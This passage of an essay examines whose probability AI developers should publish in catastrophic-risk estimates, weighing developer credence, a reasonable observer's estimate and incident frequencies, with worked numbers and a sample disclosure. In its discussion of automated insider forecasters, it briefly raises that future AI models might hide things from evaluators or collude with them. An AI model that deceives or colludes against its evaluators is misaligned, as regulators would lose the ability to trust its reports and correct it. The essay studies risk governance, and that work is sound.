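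This is an evidence-relative standard, because a company that used outdated methods or ignored available evidence would break its commitments even if its estimate was sincere. The Code's exemption for similar models also uses a kind of reference class, since it lets a company rely on the assessment of an earlier model if the company shows that the new model is similar enough in relevant respects. But the company makes the estimate and chooses the level of risk it will accept. The European Commission's AI Office, which receives the company's safety documents, has to judge whether a competent assessor could have reached the same result.

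## Which probability a published AI risk estimate should state

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to estimate their risks with state-of-the-art methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has settled what those methods are. Even full agreement about methods would not settle whose probability a developer should publish. That depends partly on what readers want the estimate for.

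### What readers do with an estimate

A regulator may compare the estimate with a limit, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe. The limit protects nobody if a developer can meet it just by feeling confident that its system is safe, so the regulator needs a probability that the developer cannot lower by changing its mind.

People exposed to the risk may want to decide whether to accept it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should jump a bridge that has begun to lift. The jump would save five minutes, and the family calculates a 1% probability of a crash that kills everyone in the car. They should refuse even if the driver sincerely puts the probability at one in a million, unless he knows something about the car or the bridge that they don't.

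Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question about humanity as a whole: how much extinction risk would a benevolent planner accept in return for faster economic growth? In their model, the planner would give up a great deal to reduce the risk, and might prefer not to build the technology at all unless the risk could be eliminated. Such a planner needs the best-supported probability, regardless of who holds it.

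Anyone comparing two developers needs the same kind of probability from both. Suppose a cautious developer reports its own credence of 2% and a confident one reports 0.5%, while an observer who had studied both would put the risk at 1% for the cautious developer and 3% for the confident one. A government that relied on the published figures would favour the more dangerous developer.

After an accident, a court or a parliament will ask what the developer believed beforehand and what evidence it had. Answering requires the developer's own credence, which somebody has to record in advance because people who know how things turned out often misremember what they expected.

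### The argument for the imposer's credence

1. A published estimate is an assertion, and honest people assert only what they believe.
2. The developer's credence draws on evidence that nobody else has, such as failed tests, near misses and plans for the next model.
3. A developer that believes 5% but publishes 1%, on the ground that an outsider would say 1%, gives its readers a false idea of what the best-informed party thinks.
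4. The developer should therefore publish its own credence.

Readers cannot tell how much of a company's low risk estimate comes from private knowledge and how much from optimism. Risk thresholds make this problem worse. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold.

A low risk estimate from a developer is weak evidence that its system is safe, though a high one can be strong evidence that it is dangerous. Suppose developers of dangerous systems put the risk below 1% in 80% of cases, and developers of safe systems do so in 95%. An estimate below 1% then multiplies the odds that the system is dangerous by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, while a higher estimate multiplies them by 0.20/0.05, or 4.

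A defender can reply that this is a reason to distrust the developer's figure but does not justify letting the developer hide it, which seems right. Premise 3 shows that a developer should disclose when its private credence is higher than its published estimate. But it does not show that a regulator should compare that credence with a limit, because a sincere figure can still be a poor measure of the danger to other people.

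### The argument for the reasonable observer

1. Anyone who exposes others to a serious danger owes them protection up to some standard.
2. A standard fails to protect people if it becomes easier to meet whenever the imposer grows more optimistic.
3. A standard that uses the imposer's credence has this defect. One that uses the probability of a competent and impartial observer does not.
4. The estimate that decides whether an exposure is acceptable should therefore be the observer's.

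Oberdiek's account of risk is based on much the same idea. Häggström adds that before AI developers release a system, they should have to show that the risk is small.

Häggström also considers consent. The taxi driver at least asks his passengers, whereas AI companies have asked almost none of the people they may be endangering. But if everyone on Earth had a veto, no large project could go ahead, so he calls instead for democratic consent from well-informed voters. Voters would not be well informed if their only risk figures depended on how confident the companies felt.

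The main objection to stating a reasonable observer's probability is that the observer is imaginary, so someone has to decide what they would believe. If the developer decides, it will probably imagine an observer who agrees with it, and the published figure will be the developer's own credence labelled as a reasonable observer's.

Even so, the change of name makes the figure easier to challenge. If the managers of the new plant say that they believe 0.1%, a neighbour can do little except doubt their sincerity. Once they attribute that belief to a competent observer, the neighbour can ask why such an observer would trust a new test so much. The managers would have to produce the observer's evidence and starting assumptions, each of which critics could attack. A better remedy is to have somebody else write the observer's estimate, as the technical integration team does in a SSHAC earthquake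 study.

### The argument for frequencies

1. The public should rely on a source of probabilities only if it can check that source's record.
2. Nobody can check a record of forecasts about a global catastrophe, which will happen once or never.
3. Smaller events that could lead to a catastrophe do recur. They include security incidents, failed safeguards and *jailbreaks* (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and anyone with the logs can count them.
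4. Developers should therefore publish how often these events occur, and no probability of catastrophe.

Nuclear engineers also lacked disasters to count. According to Jackson and colleagues, the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large study to break a catastrophic failure into smaller, observable events, estimate the probability of each and combine the probabilities. Its analysts used *fault trees*, which work back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and *event trees*, which work forward from one failure to its possible outcomes. The method requires analysts to list the ways a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues think this is reasonable for a reactor but poorly suited to general-purpose AI, which people use in open-ended settings.

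Some links in the chain also never get tested. Suppose a developer's filter lets through 0.2% of requests for help with a biological weapon, a rate the developer can measure. Analysts guess that people who are able and willing to carry out an attack will make 50 such requests a year, so about 0.1 requests a year will succeed. The analysts must then estimate the probability that a successful request leads to a mass-casualty attack. If one says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in 10, their estimates of the total risk are about 0.01% and 1% a year. Both use the same measured rate and the same guess about requests, so the hundredfold gap comes entirely from their credences about the last step.

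Failures can also be correlated. If a filter and a separate monitor each miss 1 dangerous request in 100, and their misses are independent, 1 in 10,000 gets past both. If the monitor instead misses half the dangerous requests that get past the filter, 1 in 200 gets past both, which is fifty times as many.

Researchers now base risk estimates partly on counts of past events and partly on judgement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits an attack into steps, estimates how likely each step is without AI, and uses an AI model's test scores as a rough guide to how much AI would help. Researchers have applied this method to nine models of cyber risk.

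If a developer published only the counts and dropped the total, as a defender of frequencies might propose, readers would have to supply the missing factors themselves, and most of them know less than the developer does. They might also focus on whatever is easy to measure. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a related warning that relying only on probabilistic assessment may lead people to neglect dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

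Premise 1 is also too strict. The blog worldspiritsockpuppet points out that a particular company cannot go bankrupt often enough to establish a frequency, yet investors' guesses about its bankruptcy affect its share price, which people use to make decisions. A reader replied that traders lose money when they are wrong, while most researchers who estimate the probability of extinction do not. Other companies also go bankrupt often, so a trader's results can reflect how good she is at such guesses. The example is good evidence that institutions can use subjective probabilities, but weaker evidence that they can tell good ones from bad when the event has never happened.

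Counts also depend on how hard people look. A developer that searches its logs carelessly will report fewer incidents than a careful competitor. Anthropic did not find its January 2026 incident until August. Ziosi and colleagues report that public databases of AI incidents are voluntary and use incompatible formats. Frequencies of smaller events are still worth publishing, because outsiders can use them to test the people who estimate the larger risks. If a developer predicts that its filter will fail once in 10,000 attempts and it fails once in 100, readers have good reason to distrust the developer's other probabilities.

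### The private-evidence problem

Public evidence about an AI system is too limited to support a useful risk estimate, so an observer also needs the developer's evidence and depends on what the developer shares.

Suppose one developer in ten has made an alarming discovery about its own model. The risk of catastrophe is 10% for a model with such a finding and 1% for any other, so an observer who knows nothing more should estimate the risk at 1.9%. The developer then gives the observer a file that contains no alarming finding. The observer's new estimate should depend on how developers behave when they have an alarming finding.

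| What developers do with an alarming finding | Observer's estimate after a clean file |
|---|---|
| Always hand it over | 1.0% |
| Withhold it half the time | 1.5% |
| Always withhold it | 1.9% |

In the last case the file is worthless, however much it contains. An honest developer benefits from rules that guarantee complete files, because without them observers must consider that it may be hiding something. Even with such rules, the file will omit anything the developer has failed to notice.

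Publishing the developer's credence would help here. If the plant's managers put the risk at 3.9% because of the cracked weld, while an observer with their file puts it at 1%, the gap suggests that something is missing from the file. This works only if the managers report their credence honestly, and managers who would hide a weld report might well hide their credence too.

### Outside reviewers with access

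Reviewers who work inside a company can look for evidence instead of waiting for the company to select it. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports have moved partway toward this. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law that would require the largest developers to test their models, publish summaries of the results and have at least one qualified independent evaluator review the findings. The law would also let the government delay or block a deployment that posed a catastrophic risk (Quartz, 2026).

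The value of such reviews depends on their terms. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies in which testers who could see only a model's outputs detected too few of its dangers. Deeper access, such as to training data or the model's internal workings, raises fears of theft and leaks. Ziosi and colleagues also report that many supposedly external audits are hybrids, in which the developer selects the assessor, pays for the work, defines its scope and may be able to veto publication of a bad result.

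The choice of reviewer can matter as much as the evidence. If the firm with the new plant could pick any competent observer as its reviewer, it could get a figure of 0.3% instead of 1% without anyone lying. Ziosi and colleagues collect proposals that would remove some of this freedom. Regulators could keep a list of auditors and rotate them, developers could pay into a common fund, and auditors could have a legal right to publish critical findings.

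The economist Jason Abaluck (2026) makes a more radical proposal in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI models as evaluators at every leading developer, with read-only access to code, training runs and research notes. Each model would independently forecast the probability of particular disasters over the next one to twelve months. If the combined forecast rose above a limit, regulators would intervene, most naturally by pausing development until the forecast fell.

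Abaluck is unusually careful about the event. Every forecast has to specify:

- what the developer is assumed to do, such as releasing a named model without certain safeguards
- the outcome and its severity, such as a biological incident that kills at least a million people
- the deadline
- the places and people it covers
- the part the model must have played in causing it

The evaluators would also forecast more frequent events in the same way, including release dates, test scores and minor security incidents, so that regulators could check their calibration. Regulators would then be using frequencies to test the evaluators' judgment rather than to replace it. Evaluators who predict release dates well may not predict disasters well, but if they consistently failed to predict the frequent events, that would be a good reason to ignore them.

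The plan addresses the private-evidence problem by giving the observer almost everything the developer has, and by punishing concealment with fines, loss of permission to train models and, in some cases, prosecution. Abaluck admits that future models might hide things from the evaluators or collude with them. He found that the best AI forecasters were still less accurate than superforecasters, so he would add human forecasts until that changes.

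The public would still have to take a lot on trust because, to protect trade secrets, the evaluators would release only probabilities and regulators would keep the explanations under seal. Jackson and colleagues favour *tiered* disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. A tier for independent scientists, who would see more than the public but less than regulators, would let someone without a stake criticise the reasoning.

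### Five developers and one limit

Suppose five developers can each build the same kind of system, and each may proceed if its own estimate of the catastrophic risk is below 1%. An impartial observer would say 3%. The developers are all competent, but each has a 20% chance of making an error large enough to bring its estimate below 1%. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one proceeds is:

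1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 = 1 − 0.328 ≈ 67%

When any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, whether it happens depends on the most optimistic member's estimate, not the average one, even if nobody is selfish or biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, and one release was enough to start a plague.

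Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. The group can share its evidence and reasoning, individuals can adjust their own estimates, or the group can decide together. Sharing evidence and reasoning may be impractical, and people often still disagree afterwards.

Suppose each of five equally competent developers has a 90% chance of estimating the risk below 1% if a system is safe enough, and a 20% chance if it is not. If one developer starts at even odds that the system is safe enough, its own low estimate raises those odds to 0.9/0.2, or 4.5 to 1. Learning that one other developer has decided against proceeding cuts the odds by a factor of eight, to about 0.56 to 1. If all four others have decided against, the odds are about 1 to 910. The developer can make this adjustment without hearing from the others. Its choice determines whether anyone proceeds only if the other four hold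 back, so it should ask what it would believe if they had.

A majority vote is simpler. If errors are independent, the chance that at least three of the five give an estimate below 1% is about 6%. But Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act may be skewed, since some people may be unable to act only because they thought the project was a bad idea and never pursued it. In AI, such a vote would exclude researchers who refused to start a company because they considered the technology too dangerous. A vote could instead include everyone the project would affect.

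The developers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because they use similar tests and read the same research. In the middle row of the next table, a shared mistake has a 10% chance of misleading all five developers. If it doesn't, each errs independently with probability 1/9, so each developer's total chance of error is still 20%.

| Errors | At least one estimates below 1% | A majority does | All five do |
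|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 67% | 6% | 0.03% |
| 10% chance of a shared mistake | 50% | 11% | 10% |
| Identical | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Correlated errors make it less likely that anybody proceeds and much more likely that everybody does. They also make voting less useful, since a vote cannot correct a mistake that all the voters have made.

Whether correlated errors are safer for the public depends on how the risks combine. If 3% is the right figure and the first release creates the whole danger, for example by making a dangerous model freely available, the overall risk is 2.0% with independent errors and 0.6% with identical ones. If each release instead adds its own independent 3% risk, the overall risk is close to 3% in both cases, because on average one developer proceeds either way.

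This limits what a single official observer can achieve. If all five developers had to use the estimate of one observer who was as error-prone as they are, the result would be the same as if they all made identical errors. To do better than that, the observer must be more accurate than the developers, or there must be several observers whose errors are at least partly independent and some method of pooling their estimates.

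*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support a general rule of deferring to the group. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from dissenters. They reply that successful dissenters may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse usefully corrected for it. AI companies seem to face the opposite pressure, since competition rewards them for moving first.

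### Proposals for limits on risk

Most developers' safety frameworks use *capability thresholds*, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels. A *risk threshold* specifies how much risk is too much. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example that a system must not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to apply, because risk estimates are unreliable. For now, they recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to choose capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

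A capability threshold chosen in this way still contains a risk estimate. Suppose a company will accept a rise of at most 0.1 percentage points in the yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack. Its analysts think that a model able to answer a novice's laboratory questions would add 0.05 points and that one able to guide the novice through the whole process would add 0.5, so the company sets its threshold between those two capabilities. If an impartial observer would have estimated 0.3 points for the less capable model, the threshold is too high, but a reader who sees only a description of the capability cannot tell. Companies that use capability thresholds should therefore publish how they converted risk into capability and say whose probabilities they used.

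Koessler and colleagues also warn that a risk threshold gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, so regulators may need to produce their own estimates. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that regulators should also set the acceptable level of risk, through a democratically legitimate process. Developers currently set it implicitly when they choose their safeguards, and most outsiders cannot tell what level those choices imply. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation the Federal Aviation Administration, not the companies, decides what frequency of catastrophic accidents is acceptable.

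Developers are still far from this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% on stating its risk tolerance in quantified probabilities and severities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Anterola, Ball and colleagues' *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that companies' capability thresholds differ so much that third parties struggle to compare them or to verify whether a model has crossed one. Common thresholds would help with this, but the comparison would still mislead if each company used its own credence to judge whether its models had crossed them.

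The right safety margin also depends on whose probability the regulator uses. Ziosi and colleagues say that developers' frameworks often omit the margin that the EU's Code requires. The 1% for the new plant already allows for the possibility that the test is worthless, so a regulator who added a large margin for the same doubt would count it twice. The managers' 0.1% doesn't allow for that possibility, so a regulator who had only that figure would need a tenfold margin to give the neighbours the same protection.

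Limits designed for one kind of probability may also be hard to apply to another. Saeri and colleagues write that their experts gave several catastrophes probabilities of 10% or more, even with safeguards, and that such probabilities would be unacceptable under most risk-governance frameworks. At 10% this is hard to dispute. But a limit for airliners applies to a frequency that regulators can check against a long record of flights, and they have no such record for checking an average of experts' credences. If the average were close to the limit, regulators would have to decide how much to trust the experts before they could usefully compare the two.

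A risk limit must also apply to a stated period or to the total risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% probability of extinction in exchange for continued AI development, a number he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

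### A sample disclosure

The firm with the new plant could avoid most of these confusions by publishing all three probabilities with their sources. Suppose outside reviewers who have seen the firm's complete file write the observer's estimate, and the managers record their own estimate before seeing the reviewers'. The disclosure might read as follows.

**Event:** the plant fails during its first start-up and injures at least one person.

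| Probability | Figure | Evidence behind it | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-class frequency | 2% | 2 injurious failures in the 100 most similar start-ups | Takes no account of this plant's test |
| Outside reviewers' estimate | 1% | The same records, plus the passed test | The reviewers think a plant that will fail has a 1 in 2 chance of passing |
| Managers' credence | 0.1% | The same records and the same test | The managers think such a plant has only a 1 in 20 chance of passing |

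**Range among competent observers:** 0.3% to 2.3%.

**What would change the figures:** a study of whether the test loads the plant's weakest joint.

A neighbour can see from this that the firm and the reviewers disagree only about how reliable the test is, and that more work could settle the question. A regulator with a 0.5% limit can see that the plant exceeds it by the reviewers' estimate but meets it by the managers' estimate.

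An AI developer could use the same form, but entering "no catastrophes so far" in the first row would be accurate and nearly useless. The developer could instead report how often its safeguards failed in a stated number of attempts, making clear that this is not the frequency of catastrophes.

### The case against three numbers

One objection is that readers will choose the number they like. The firm would quote 0.1% in its advertisements, and its opponents would quote 2%. Someone trying to be fair might average the three estimates and get 1.03%, but that result looks sensible here only by coincidence. Averaging counts the start-up records three times, because the reviewers and the managers both started from the 2%.

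Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores may hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Readers could mistake three guesses about the risk of an AI catastrophe for measurements if the guesses were given as decimals. They might also be impressed that two of the guesses agreed, even if both came from the same survey.

A firm that publishes "a reasonable observer would say 1%, and we say 0.1%" comes close to admitting that its own view is unreasonable. Its lawyers would advise it to make the two figures match, which would hide the disagreement the form was designed to reveal. Having different people write the two estimates reduces this danger. But managers who expect the reviewers to say 1% can still write 1% themselves, whatever they believe, and nobody can check their beliefs directly. Internal messages may later show that they misstated their beliefs, which matters under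 a law with a good-faith test, like California's SB 53.

A regulator could respond by requiring only the reviewers' figure, which is simpler and harder for the firm to manipulate. This would work for applying a limit, but a court would have no record of what the managers believed, and the reviewers would get no warning if the managers were more worried than the reviewers were. The best compromise is probably to put the reviewers' estimate and its range at the top, as the only figure that counts towards the limit, and the frequency below it as evidence. The managers' credence could go to the regulator under seal, which would make it less useful for advertising, but it would have to be published if it were higher than the reviewers' estimate.
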